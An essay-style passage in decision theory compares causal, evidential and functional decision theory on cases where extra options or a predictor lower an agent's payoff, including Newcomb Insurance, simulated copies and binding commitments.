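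These are good reasons not to define the principle in terms of her credences, but her credences may still explain why she changes her mind. Gallow's condition also looks ad hoc, since it exempts exactly the cycles that caused the problem. In its favour, the amended principle still rules something out, as he shows with a case called Fortunate Prediction.

### A duplicate box that costs eight dollars

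In Fortunate Prediction, boxes F and F* are alike in every way the agent cares about:

| | He forecast F or F* | He forecast G |
|---|---|---|
| Take F | $50 | $0 |
| Take F* | $50 | $0 |
| Take G | $0 | $60 |

The predictor is right 80% of the time about which column applies. Suppose first that the agent can choose only F or G and is equally inclined towards each. She then thinks the two predictions are equally likely, so U(F) = $25 and U(G) = $30. She therefore starts to lean towards G, which makes G look even better, so she settles on it.

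When F* is added and she is equally inclined toward each of the three boxes, her credence that he forecast F or F* is 60%. Then U(F) = U(F*) = $30 and U(G) = $24, so she settles on F or F*. Orthodox CDT therefore permits F on the larger menu, although it forbids F on the smaller one. The pairwise preferences contain no cycle, so this violates even the amended principle.

Gallow doesn't take the example further, but his figures also make F* a harmful option. An agent who takes G averages 0.8 × $60 = $48, and one who takes F or F* averages 0.8 × $50 = $40. Adding F*, a copy of the box F that she would otherwise have left, therefore lowers her average payoff by $8.

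The loss depends on where her deliberation starts. The two F boxes look better than G only if her combined inclination towards them is above about 58%. If she treats them as one option and begins evenly divided between "an F box" and G, she still settles on G. "An F box" and G are both ratifiable, so requiring ratifiability doesn't help her decide between them.

The revised causal theory that Gallow defends in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* avoids the problem because its recommendations don't depend on the agent's inclinations. Duplicating an option never changes them, which he counts as a merit. An agent who takes G will think she is $38 better off than she would be with F, while one who takes F will think she is $28 better off than she would be with G, so the theory recommends G with or without the copy.

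### A tragedy of the commons within one person

The agent still loses $60 on Gallow's account of irrelevant options, and Gallow doesn't claim otherwise. He advises causal theorists to accept the loss as a tragedy of the commons within one person. In a tragedy of the commons, each herder does best by putting one more animal on the shared pasture, but together they ruin it. Gallow compares an agent who can't bind her future self to a series of agents who can't coordinate, so that each can choose rationally while together they lose money.

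He adds that EDT has similar problems. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a dynamic case in which EDT agents predictably do worse than CDT agents. He also holds that for almost any two theories, there is a case that favours one and a case that favours the other. This answers the claim that only CDT leads to predictable losses, but it doesn't make paying the $60 seem more sensible.

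Gallow concludes that this defence also requires causal theorists to give up Ian Wells's argument against EDT. Wells described a sequence of choices in which followers of EDT predictably earn less than causal agents, but an argument of the same form would count against anyone who pays for a different order of boxes.

Schwarz agrees that a bad result from a sequence of choices doesn't show that any one of them was irrational. But he denies that the case is a tragedy of the commons. Herders overgraze because each cares about their own animals, and they would stop if they all cared only about the total good. The agent's earlier and later selves both want only the highest total payoff, so their interests don't conflict.

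That seems right, but the two selves can still disagree. Suppose the predictor has filled the boxes and, before she picks her first box, the agent can bind herself not to switch. Whether CDT recommends binding depends on what the predictor foresees.

Gallow's predictor forecasts only the final box, and he is right 80% of the time however she ends up with it. If she binds herself, her final box is worth $0 on average and she avoids the fee. Under CDT, binding is therefore worth $60, and her earlier self would stop her later self from switching if she could. The two selves disagree because, under CDT, her final box counts as evidence about the forecast only while she has yet to choose it. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer paid on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for the same reason. In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) blames this shift for the guaranteed losses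 CDT can produce and concludes that the theory is wrong.

In Schwarz's version, the predictor foresees the first box and also whether she will switch. Suppose he is never wrong about the first box:

| | He forecast that she would switch | He forecast that she would stay |
|---|---|---|
| She stays with her first box | −$100 | $0 |
| She pays $60 and switches | −$60 | $40 |

Switching is $40 better whatever the predictor forecast, even before the agent has picked a box. Her earlier self agrees with her later self and wouldn't bind her, so the case doesn't resemble a tragedy of the commons. Schwarz thinks it is closer to Newcomb's problem. The predictor foresees how each kind of agent will respond to the offer, so a causal agent's first box holds a bill for $100, while an evidential agent's is empty.

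This excuse is weaker than in Newcomb's problem, though, because one of the three boxes always holds $100, one holds nothing and one holds the bill, whoever is playing. Schwarz says that the causal agent's options at the first choice are, strictly speaking, no worse than anyone else's.

Schwarz also argues that her first choice has no equilibrium, which would let a causal theorist say that CDT never approved her first step. But his table for this choice subtracts the fee from the contents of the box she takes first, when it should subtract it from the contents of the box she ends up with. Suppose the predictor foresaw that she would start with A and switch to B. Her correct total is then −$60 if she starts with A, $40 if she starts with B and −$160 if she starts with C. An agent who is equally inclined towards the three boxes therefore values each of them at −$60. If the predictor can foresee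 how her indecision will end, remaining undecided is also worth −$60. No box looks better than staying undecided, so this is an equilibrium by Schwarz's own test. CDT therefore lets her reach a first box and then requires her to pay the fee.

She avoids the loss if the predictor can't foresee how her indecision ends. As Schwarz told Gallow in the comments on *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, all three forecasts are then equally likely. The next box is worth no more to her than the one she has, so she keeps her $60.

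### Newcomb Insurance

The agent in Utility Cycle could have saved $60 by controlling both of her choices at once. Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a defence of EDT according to Weirich's (2015) review, includes a case called Newcomb Insurance in which an agent can do worse by controlling both choices at once. Neal argues that nobody could set up such a case by realistic means.

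Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* describes an agent who first faces a small Newcomb problem. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box. Before anyone opens it, she must bet on whether he forecast her choice correctly. Betting that he was right wins her $25 or loses her $75, and betting that he was wrong wins her $75 or loses her $25. She is almost certain that he foresaw her choice.

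| | He forecast one box | He forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If she makes the two choices separately, she has already chosen her boxes when she bets. She believes that the predictor foresaw that choice, so she bets that he was right. She knows she will bet this way when she chooses the boxes, which leaves her with the top row and the third row. If she supposes that she will take one box, she expects $125, and taking both would have got her only $25. If she supposes that she will take both, she expects $25, and she would have lost $75 by taking one. Taking one box and taking both are therefore both ratifiable.

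Ahmed objects that a causal agent will follow a strictly dominated sequence of choices. Taking one box and betting that the predictor was right always pays $50 less than taking both and betting that he was wrong. Taking both and betting that he was right always pays $50 less than taking one and betting that he was wrong. Causal theorists defend two-boxing on the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an option when she knows that another would pay more. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle for single choices also supports it for sequences, where CDT violates it.

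Schwarz replies that the principle tells an agent to do the best she can in her current decision. When she chooses the boxes, she has no direct control over the later bet, so a better result that depends on a different bet is no more available to her than one that depends on someone else's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers Ahmed similarly. It says that a person can adopt a single option at will but can carry out a sequence only by making each choice at the time, so the sequence is rational if each of its choices is.

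This is a good reply to Ahmed's charge of inconsistency, and ignoring the dominating sequences needn't make the agent poorer here. If she settles on one box, she gets $125, the same as an agent who follows EDT.

### Controlling both choices at once

If the agent chooses the boxes and the bet together, all four rows of the table are on one menu. She can no longer settle on taking one box and betting that the predictor was right. If she supposes she will choose that option, she is confident that the opaque box holds $100, so taking both boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong looks worth $175.

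None of the other rows is ratifiable either. If she supposes she will take one box and bet against the predictor, the bottom row again looks worth $175. If she supposes she will take both boxes, whichever way she bets, she expects the opaque box to be empty, so the second row is best at $75.

Schwarz therefore adds a coin, which she can toss to decide between one box and both. The predictor foresees that she will toss it but not how it will land, so he has to guess. A toss pays the following on average:

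| | He forecast one box | He forecast both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin, then bet he was right | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, then bet he was wrong | $125 | $25 |

If she supposes that she will toss the coin and bet that he was wrong, she thinks the two forecasts are equally likely. This plan is then worth ($125 + $25)/2 = $75, and no other plan is worth more. It is the only ratifiable plan of the six.

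When the agent controls the choices separately, one-boxing is still ratifiable after Schwarz adds the coin, so she can settle on it and leave with $125. Control over both choices costs her $50 on average.

With these payoffs, one-boxing only ties with tossing the coin. An agent who is confident that the opaque box holds $100 would also average $125 by tossing the coin, since she would then bet against the predictor. Raising the prize for a correct bet on the predictor from $25 to $26 breaks the tie in favor of one-boxing, which is worth $126 when followed by that bet. An agent who controls both choices is still left with the coin and $75, so the result doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

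The loss has the same source as in Newcomb's problem. If the contents of the box are fixed, controlling both choices cannot lower the agent's expected payoff. With $100 in the box, the coin plan averages $125, the same as taking one box and betting that the predictor was right. With an empty box, the coin plan averages $25, while the separate choices lose $75. But the box is certain to hold $100 for an agent who settles on one-boxing, and has only an even chance of holding it for an agent who tosses the coin. Schwarz therefore says that the separate chooser has better options.

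He advises an agent who can bind her later bet to leave it open. But under his own version of CDT, she could not settle on following this advice. If she supposes that she will take one box and leave the bet open, she is sure that the opaque box holds $100. Taking both boxes and binding herself to bet against the predictor then looks worth $175 to her. Having the power to bind her bet therefore keeps her from settling on one-boxing. Before the predictor makes his forecast, she could rationally pay up to $50 to have this power removed, but after he has filled the box, she has no reason to give it up.

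An agent who follows EDT doesn't have this problem. She assigns a value of $125 to taking one box and betting on the predictor, and she chooses that plan whether she makes the two choices together or separately.

### Which equilibrium does she reach?

The $50 loss assumes that the separate chooser settles on one box. With the coin available, she has three ratifiable options at her first choice, and controlling both choices affects her differently depending on which she would have taken:

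| What she does when choosing separately | Separate choices | Combined choice | Effect of controlling both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | $125 | $75 | Loses $50 |
| Tosses the coin | $75 | $75 | None |
| Takes both boxes | $25 | $75 | Gains $50 |

Schwarz prefers what he calls best-equilibrium CDT, under which she should choose the best of her ratifiable options. Like the extra rule he suggested for Ahmed's coin, it ranks those options as EDT does, and the separate chooser gets her $125 because of that ranking. Under what he calls permissive CDT, she may take any ratifiable option, and controlling both choices might harm or help her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the choice among several ratifiable options as an open problem for CDT.

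Skyrms's model of deliberation doesn't guarantee the best equilibrium either. Leave out the coin, and suppose that the agent expects to bet that the predictor was right. If x is her inclination to take one box and he is almost never wrong:

U(one box) = 125x − 75(1 − x) = 200x − 75

U(both boxes) = 25

One-boxing looks better only when x is above one half. If she starts above that point, she moves towards taking one box and getting $125, and if she starts below it, she moves towards taking both boxes and getting $25. An agent who is equally likely to start on either side averages $75, the same as she would get by controlling both choices and tossing the coin. So control over both choices lowers her expected payoff only if something makes her more likely to start by favouring one box, or if she follows a rule like Schwarz's.

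An agent's decision rule also affects whether she will carry out her own plans. In Schwarz's Two Buttons case, an agent decides whether to press one button and then whether to press another. A predictor who is never wrong has forecast both decisions and set the payoffs accordingly. If he forecast that she would press only the first button, she gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 for anything else. If he made any other forecast, she gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise.

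The only ratifiable plan is to press both buttons, for $10. She can't settle on pressing only the first, because she would then expect $12 from it and $15 from pressing neither. Once she has pressed the first button, though, she can no longer press neither, so stopping there becomes ratifiable and is worth $12. Best-equilibrium CDT, which initially recommended pressing both, now recommends stopping. Permissive CDT still allows her to press the second button.

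Newcomb Insurance with a coin is a different kind of failure because best-equilibrium CDT rejects the combined plan at the first step. Schwarz argues that whenever this theory approves a plan but wouldn't let the agent carry it out one choice at a time, control over the whole plan is a sign that she has worse options. His proof assumes, among other things, that she knows what she would later do after each choice she could make now. He leaves open some unusual cases where she doesn't know this.

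## What the predictor reads, and when the agent can still act, 2017 to 2026

The effect of an extra option often depends on how the predictor makes his forecast. On the toll road, adding the cheapest route cost the driver money if the predictor based his forecast on her inclinations, but saved her money if he foresaw her actual route. The method also matters in causal decision theory (CDT), which counts an effect on the forecast only if the agent's choice causes it.

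### Four kinds of forecast

| What the forecast responds to | Does deliberating cause the forecast? | Does CDT count the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Traits she had before she deliberated | No | No |
| Her final act | No, unless causes can work backwards in time | No, with the same exception |
| Her inclinations as she deliberates | Yes, until he reads them | Only for choices she makes before he reads them |
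| A simulation of her deliberation | The simulated person's deliberation does | Yes, if she might be the simulated person |

Saying that a predictor foresees the final act describes his accuracy but not his method. Neal, like Nozick, excludes a predictor who looks directly into the future. If taking one box caused the earlier forecast, CDT would recommend taking one box, and the two theories would agree. Without backward causation, the predictor must work from something that exists before the act, and the act doesn't cause the forecast, however well the two match.

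Predictions based on the agent's inclinations are the most awkward kind. Neal requires the predictor to fill the boxes before the agent starts deliberating, because otherwise her deliberation could influence him. Suppose he reads her mind ten minutes into her deliberation. Under CDT, her best plan would be to spend those ten minutes firmly resolved to take one box, and then take both. She may not be able to form a resolution that she expects to drop, but if she can, its effect on the forecast counts under CDT.

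A predictor can respond perfectly to an agent's inclinations and still forecast her acts poorly. Neal mentions a version by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in which the agent takes one box with probability p, and the predictor puts in the million with the same probability. Her average payoff is $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. Evidential decision theory (EDT) therefore recommends p = 1, while CDT takes the contents as given and recommends p = 0. The forecast matches her act with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only one half when p is one half.

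### A town of Norwegians and Italians

Neal argues that ordinary statistics could support a real Newcomb problem, and that taking both boxes would then be right. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, reading and diet, and may also differ in how they tend to approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or even bowling scores.

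Suppose, for example, that half the town is Norwegian and half is Italian, and that 80% of the Norwegians and 20% of the Italians take one box. The predictor forecasts one box for every Norwegian and two for every Italian. He is right about 80% of the people who take one box and 80% of those who take both.

| Average winnings | Norwegians | Italians | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
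| Those who take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |

Within each group, people who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. One-boxers are richer across the whole town only because most of them are Norwegian, and taking one box doesn't make anyone Norwegian.

For this to be a Newcomb problem, the participant mustn't know which differences the predictor uses. Neal criticises a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger for breaking this condition. In the story, an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. Such students nearly always take both boxes, so the contestant can work out before she chooses that the opaque box is empty. Under EDT too, she should then take both boxes.

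A defender of EDT can correctly reply that the participant in the town doesn't know which column she belongs in, and that her choice is evidence about it. But the table shows that this is evidence about her background, which she can't change.

Neal's "impersonal" Newcomb problem puts more pressure on EDT. The predictor makes a single forecast for a whole population. He fills everybody's opaque box if most people would take one box, and nobody's otherwise. Participants learn that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%. Suppose that a participant thinks these equally likely and considers herself typical. If she takes one box, her credence that most people do so becomes

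(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

EDT therefore recommends taking one box, just as it would with a predictor who was 80% accurate about each individual. But all the participants find the same amount in the opaque box, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. The complaint that two-boxers end up poorer is therefore false when they are compared with one-boxers in the same game.

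In the town, the extra option can hurt the group even though it helps a person who gets it alone. Suppose the transparent box is locked for everyone, so they can take only the opaque one, and the predictor fills every opaque box. If the transparent box is then unlocked for one participant, and the predictor still relies on records that the unlocking doesn't affect, she gains $1,000. If it is unlocked for the whole town and the predictor learns how people respond, average winnings fall from $1,000,000 to $500,500. This resembles the road permits in Braess's network, where a driver's own permit shortened her trip but other drivers' permits lengthened it.

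### When the agent may be the simulated person

Neal thinks a predictor could reach 99.99% accuracy only by simulating the participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail, which is far beyond present technology and may be impossible. He also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. On that assumption, the simulated person would be conscious, and the participant couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation.

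If she is the copy, her choice determines what the predictor puts in the box. Taking one box instead of both therefore has these effects on the real participant's winnings:

| If she is the real participant | If she is the copy |
|---|---|
| $1,000 less | $1,000,000 more |

If she thinks she is as likely to be the copy as not, then under CDT taking one box is worth ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both. This calculation doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy. Taking one box remains better under CDT as long as her credence that she is the copy is above 1 in 1,001.

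The transparent box then does almost no harm to an agent who follows CDT. If the predictor is 99.99% accurate, having the box available costs her about $100 on average, compared with about $999,000 when she is sure she is the real participant.

The argument works only if the copy cares about the real participant's money. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her not to, since their thoughts are nearly identical and she never knows that she is the copy. If she cared only about her own fate, she should choose as if she were real, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. CDT would also recommend both boxes if the simulation weren't conscious or if the copy could detect flaws in her surroundings, because in either case the real participant would know that she was real.

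A computer program would be much easier to copy. The predictor could run it in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine and predict its choice perfectly. Neal sets this case aside because Newcomb's problem concerns human beings, and because it is unclear whether two runs of one program would be two conscious beings.

Neal also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and predicts whatever the majority choose. The participant then does best if she and her copies each take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. She averages eight cents more than $1,000,000, because a single copy that takes both boxes doesn't change the majority. Neal uses this small gain to reject the idea that she and her copies should count as one person who must always make the same choice.

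We can apply his reasoning to the Adversarial Offer, which he doesn't do himself. Suppose the seller forecasts by simulating the buyer, so there is a real buyer and a copy, and the buyer doesn't know which she is. She thinks her counterpart will certainly buy a box and is equally likely to choose either one.

- Buying a box is worth 50 cents to her. Half the time the two choices match and the real buyer loses $1, and half the time they differ and the real buyer gains $2.
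- Declining is worth $1. It brings nothing if she is the real buyer, but if she is the copy, it leads the seller to fill both boxes, and the real buyer gains $2.

So declining can now look better than buying either box, which Oesterheld and Conitzer's proof ruled out for an agent who was sure she was real. But she still can't settle on declining, because if she is certain that her counterpart will decline too, buying a box is worth $1 and declining is worth nothing. Being unsure whether she is the copy therefore doesn't give her a stable way to avoid the harm here, although it nearly eliminates the harm in Newcomb's problem.

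### Changing her mind in Newcomb Insurance

Neal argues that no statistical predictor could set up Newcomb Insurance, in which the participant also bets on whether the prediction was right. He considers a participant who uses CDT to choose the boxes and the bet as a single plan. She wavers between taking one box and both, but either way she plans to bet that the predictor was wrong.

Neal describes a setup in which the agent's wavering shows up as button presses. A display shows "1" or "2", and pressing a button switches it. The number showing when a timer runs out becomes her choice, but she doesn't know exactly when it will run out. Whenever the other number looks better, she presses the button. Each press is also evidence about what she will end up choosing, so the other number soon looks better again. Her final number is effectively random.

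This conflicts with the accuracy that the case requires:

1. If p is her credence that he forecast one box, the plan to take both is worth 200p − 25 dollars, and the plan to take one is worth 75. They are equal only when p is one half.
2. If her final choice is random and has no connection with the forecast, she must then think that the predictor has a 50% chance of being right, however often she finishes on "1".
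3. The case needs a predictor who is more than 75% accurate, because otherwise it wouldn't make sense to bet on him after choosing the boxes.

Only a simulation detailed enough to follow every press could predict her that accurately. Neal suggests that a similar argument might rule out the Adversarial Offer, but it would be weaker there because the seller needs to be right only slightly more than half the time if he puts a little over $2 in each box instead of $3. The rock-paper-scissors program mentioned earlier had a modest edge over people who were trying to be unpredictable.

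If the predictor uses a simulation, she can settle on taking one box and betting that he was right. This plan is worth $125 to her if she expects her counterpart to choose it too. Taking both boxes and betting against the predictor would bring $175 if she is real but cost the real participant $75 if she is the copy, so its average payoff is $50. She therefore avoids the $50 loss that control over both choices caused earlier, when she couldn't settle on the $125 plan. Neal finds other equilibria too, and chooses this one because it has the highest expected payoff. He doubts that the case is realistic even as fantasy, since indecision could magnify the smallest error in the simulation.

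### Judging the act or the procedure

Neal's agent takes one box because she may be the copy. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue that an agent who knows she is real should also take one box. As with the merchant's coin, she compares the possible outputs of her decision procedure and supposes that the forecast changes with them. They compare her and the predictor to two working calculators. If we suppose that one shows a certain answer to 6288 + 1048, we should suppose that the other shows it too.

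Functional decision theory doesn't treat every correlation this way. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking is harmless. The lesion doesn't contain a model of the agent's reasoning, so under functional decision theory she should smoke, as she should under causal decision theory.

To show that the two cases differ, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent a binding commitment to take only one box, which takes effect before the forecast, and another not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first and refuse the second. A causal theorist can explain this difference without a new kind of dependence, because the first commitment causes a better forecast while the second has no effect on the lesion. If the first took effect after the forecast, she would refuse it too.

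Causal theorists often say that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem is unfair if it rewards people for how they decide, for example by paying only those who choose whatever comes first in the alphabet. But they reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes he expects the agent to take, so she can get the million by predictably taking one box, whatever her reasons.

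*On Functional Decision Theory* sets out Schwarz's objections to a paper he had reviewed for a philosophy journal. He holds that we should judge the act the agent can now perform. In his main example, Donald has done something that would ruin him if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet in exchange for money. Like the cashier's ability to open the safe, Donald's ability to pay is a harmful option, because nobody would gain by blackmailing him if he couldn't pay.

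Functional decision theory can imply that Donald should refuse to pay a blackmailer, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane if the price is a single dollar, since Donald has already received the threat and can't undo that. But Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

The two sides also measure success differently. Among people being blackmailed, those who pay do better, but people known to refuse may do better over a lifetime because they receive fewer threats. Schwarz accepts that the lifetime comparison would matter to an engineer designing an agent, but he points out that the best design depends on the environment, which might contain somebody who punishes followers of functional decision theory. The engineer could also build a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying. That agent would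 deter blackmailers too, though it would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The lifetime comparison depends on how much the blackmailer demands and how accurately he predicts. Suppose that ruin costs $1,000,000, and that he threatens only people he expects to pay. If he demands $1, a policy of refusing does better only if he is wrong about fewer than one person in a million. If he demands $100,000, it does better as long as he is wrong about fewer than 9%. So someone who judges policies can agree with Schwarz that it is better to pay the $1 unless the blackmailer is almost never wrong. They disagree about the $100,000 if his error rate is below 9%, because Schwarz's argument for paying applies whenever paying costs less than ruin.

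Neal raises a different difficulty for functional decision theory. A statistical predictor has no model of the agent's procedure. If the theory therefore recommends taking both boxes in the town, its followers leave with less than one-boxers, the same complaint Yudkowsky and Soares make about CDT. If it recommends one box, the agent has to suppose that the earlier participants in the predictor's records would also have chosen differently, which Neal finds extravagant. If the predictor instead runs a conscious simulation, CDT already recommends one box, so the new theory isn't needed.

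That leaves models that follow her reasoning but are too simple to be conscious. Neal doesn't know whether any exist, but Yudkowsky and Soares count even notes on scratch paper as a possible model. If they are right, many of the more realistic predictors may use models like these. The two theories still disagree about such predictors, and Neal's argument about the copy doesn't help.

### Decision theory as a variable

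Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, formalizes one version of the comparison between procedures. In the model, the agent's decision theory is a variable that causes her act and may also cause the forecast. Other traits, such as age and education, can influence the theory, the act and the forecast, but the act has no effect on the forecast. Sjölander then asks how much people would win on average if everyone were made to follow a given theory, which is what a policymaker would want to know.

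Let x be the sum in the transparent box and z the sum that may be in the opaque one. Let c be the probability of a two-box forecast if everyone follows CDT, and e the probability if everyone follows EDT. Assuming that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, the averages are:

average under CDT = x + z(1 − c)

average under EDT = z(1 − e)

The difference c − e is the causal effect of the theory on the forecast, which Sjölander calls Δ. CDT does better if Δ is less than x/z. With the usual amounts, x/z is 0.001, so EDT does better if following CDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

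A predictor can be accurate even when Δ is zero. In the town of Norwegians and Italians, the predictor is 80% accurate, but teaching everyone CDT wouldn't change who belongs to which church. As long as he uses his old records, Δ is zero and people win $1,000 more on average with CDT than with EDT. If he remained 80% accurate whichever theory people learned, c would be 0.8 and e would be 0.2, and people would win $599,000 more on average with EDT.

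Sjölander assumes that two theories that always recommend the same act have the same effect on the forecast. This is close to the fairness condition that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, because it excludes a predictor who punishes people for their reasoning itself. A policymaker can use the calculation to decide which theory to teach, but Schwarz could accept every figure and still say that someone facing two already filled boxes should take both.

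### Binding before the forecast

In *Posts on: Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that an agent should bind herself to taking one box if she can do so before the prediction. CDT recommends this because binding herself at that point can cause the predictor to fill the box. EDT and functional decision theory already favour taking one box, so binding herself to it is consistent with both.

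Schwarz found that many of his students who favoured taking one box were thinking about commitment rather than evidence. They would also take one box if both were transparent, although evidential decision theory recommends taking both in that case.

The agreement depends on binding having an effect on the forecast. We can find the most that a CDT agent should pay by using Sjölander's formula, with Δ now standing for how much binding lowers the chance of a two-box forecast:

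highest price = zΔ − x

She gains zΔ from the better forecast and gives up the x in the transparent box. If the predictor is 90% accurate about people who aren't bound, this gives:

| How the predictor responds to binding | Δ | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| He knows that she is bound to take one box | 0.9 | $899,000 |
| He doesn't know, but is still 90% accurate about her act | 0.8 | $799,000 |
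| He uses only traits that binding doesn't change | 0 | Nothing, since binding would lose her $1,000 |

The agent may not know whether the predictor has already made its forecast. If the probability that the forecast is still to come is t, the highest price worth paying for binding is tzΔ − x. If the predictor would know that she was bound, free binding is worth accepting when t is above about 1 in 900. Like the participant who might be the copy, she needs only a small chance of influencing the forecast.

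An agent who follows EDT gains less from binding herself, because she would take one box anyway. She should pay up to $100,000 in the first row of the table and nothing in the other two. Even an agent who follows functional decision theory can gain from binding if the predictor makes mistakes about free agents but not about bound ones, although Yudkowsky and Soares write that such agents have no need of it. In their example the predictor is right 99% of the time, so a free one-boxer averages $990,000 and should pay up to $10,000 for a lock that he can see.

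### What it is worth to remove the option

In general, the most an agent would pay to remove an option is her expected payoff if she removes it now minus her expected payoff if she keeps it. The payoff from keeping it must be calculated from what she expects to do later, even if she now thinks that would be a mistake. A CDT agent's price depends on when she is asked. The figures below assume that the predictor is 90% accurate in the first two cases and 75% accurate in the third, and that he takes account of any option removed before he makes his forecast.

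| What she would remove | Before the forecast | After the forecast, before she chooses | As she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's transparent box | Pays up to $899,000 | Must receive at least $1,000 | Must receive at least $1,000 |
| The two boxes in the Frustrater | Pays up to $32.50 | Pays up to $32.50 | Must receive at least $10 |
| The two boxes in the Adversarial Offer | Pays up to $0.25 | Pays up to $0.25 | Must receive at least $0.50 |

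In Newcomb's problem, the extra option lowers the agent's payoff by changing the forecast, so removing it after the forecast is too late. In the other two cases, an agent who follows CDT is harmed by the boxes she will later take, so removing them remains worthwhile until she starts to choose, when she stops treating her choice as evidence about their contents. An agent who follows EDT would pay nothing to remove the boxes at any stage, because she wouldn't take them.

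The first row fits the view that the predictor simply gives some agents worse options. That view doesn't explain why the last two columns differ in the other rows, because the boxes and their contents stay the same.
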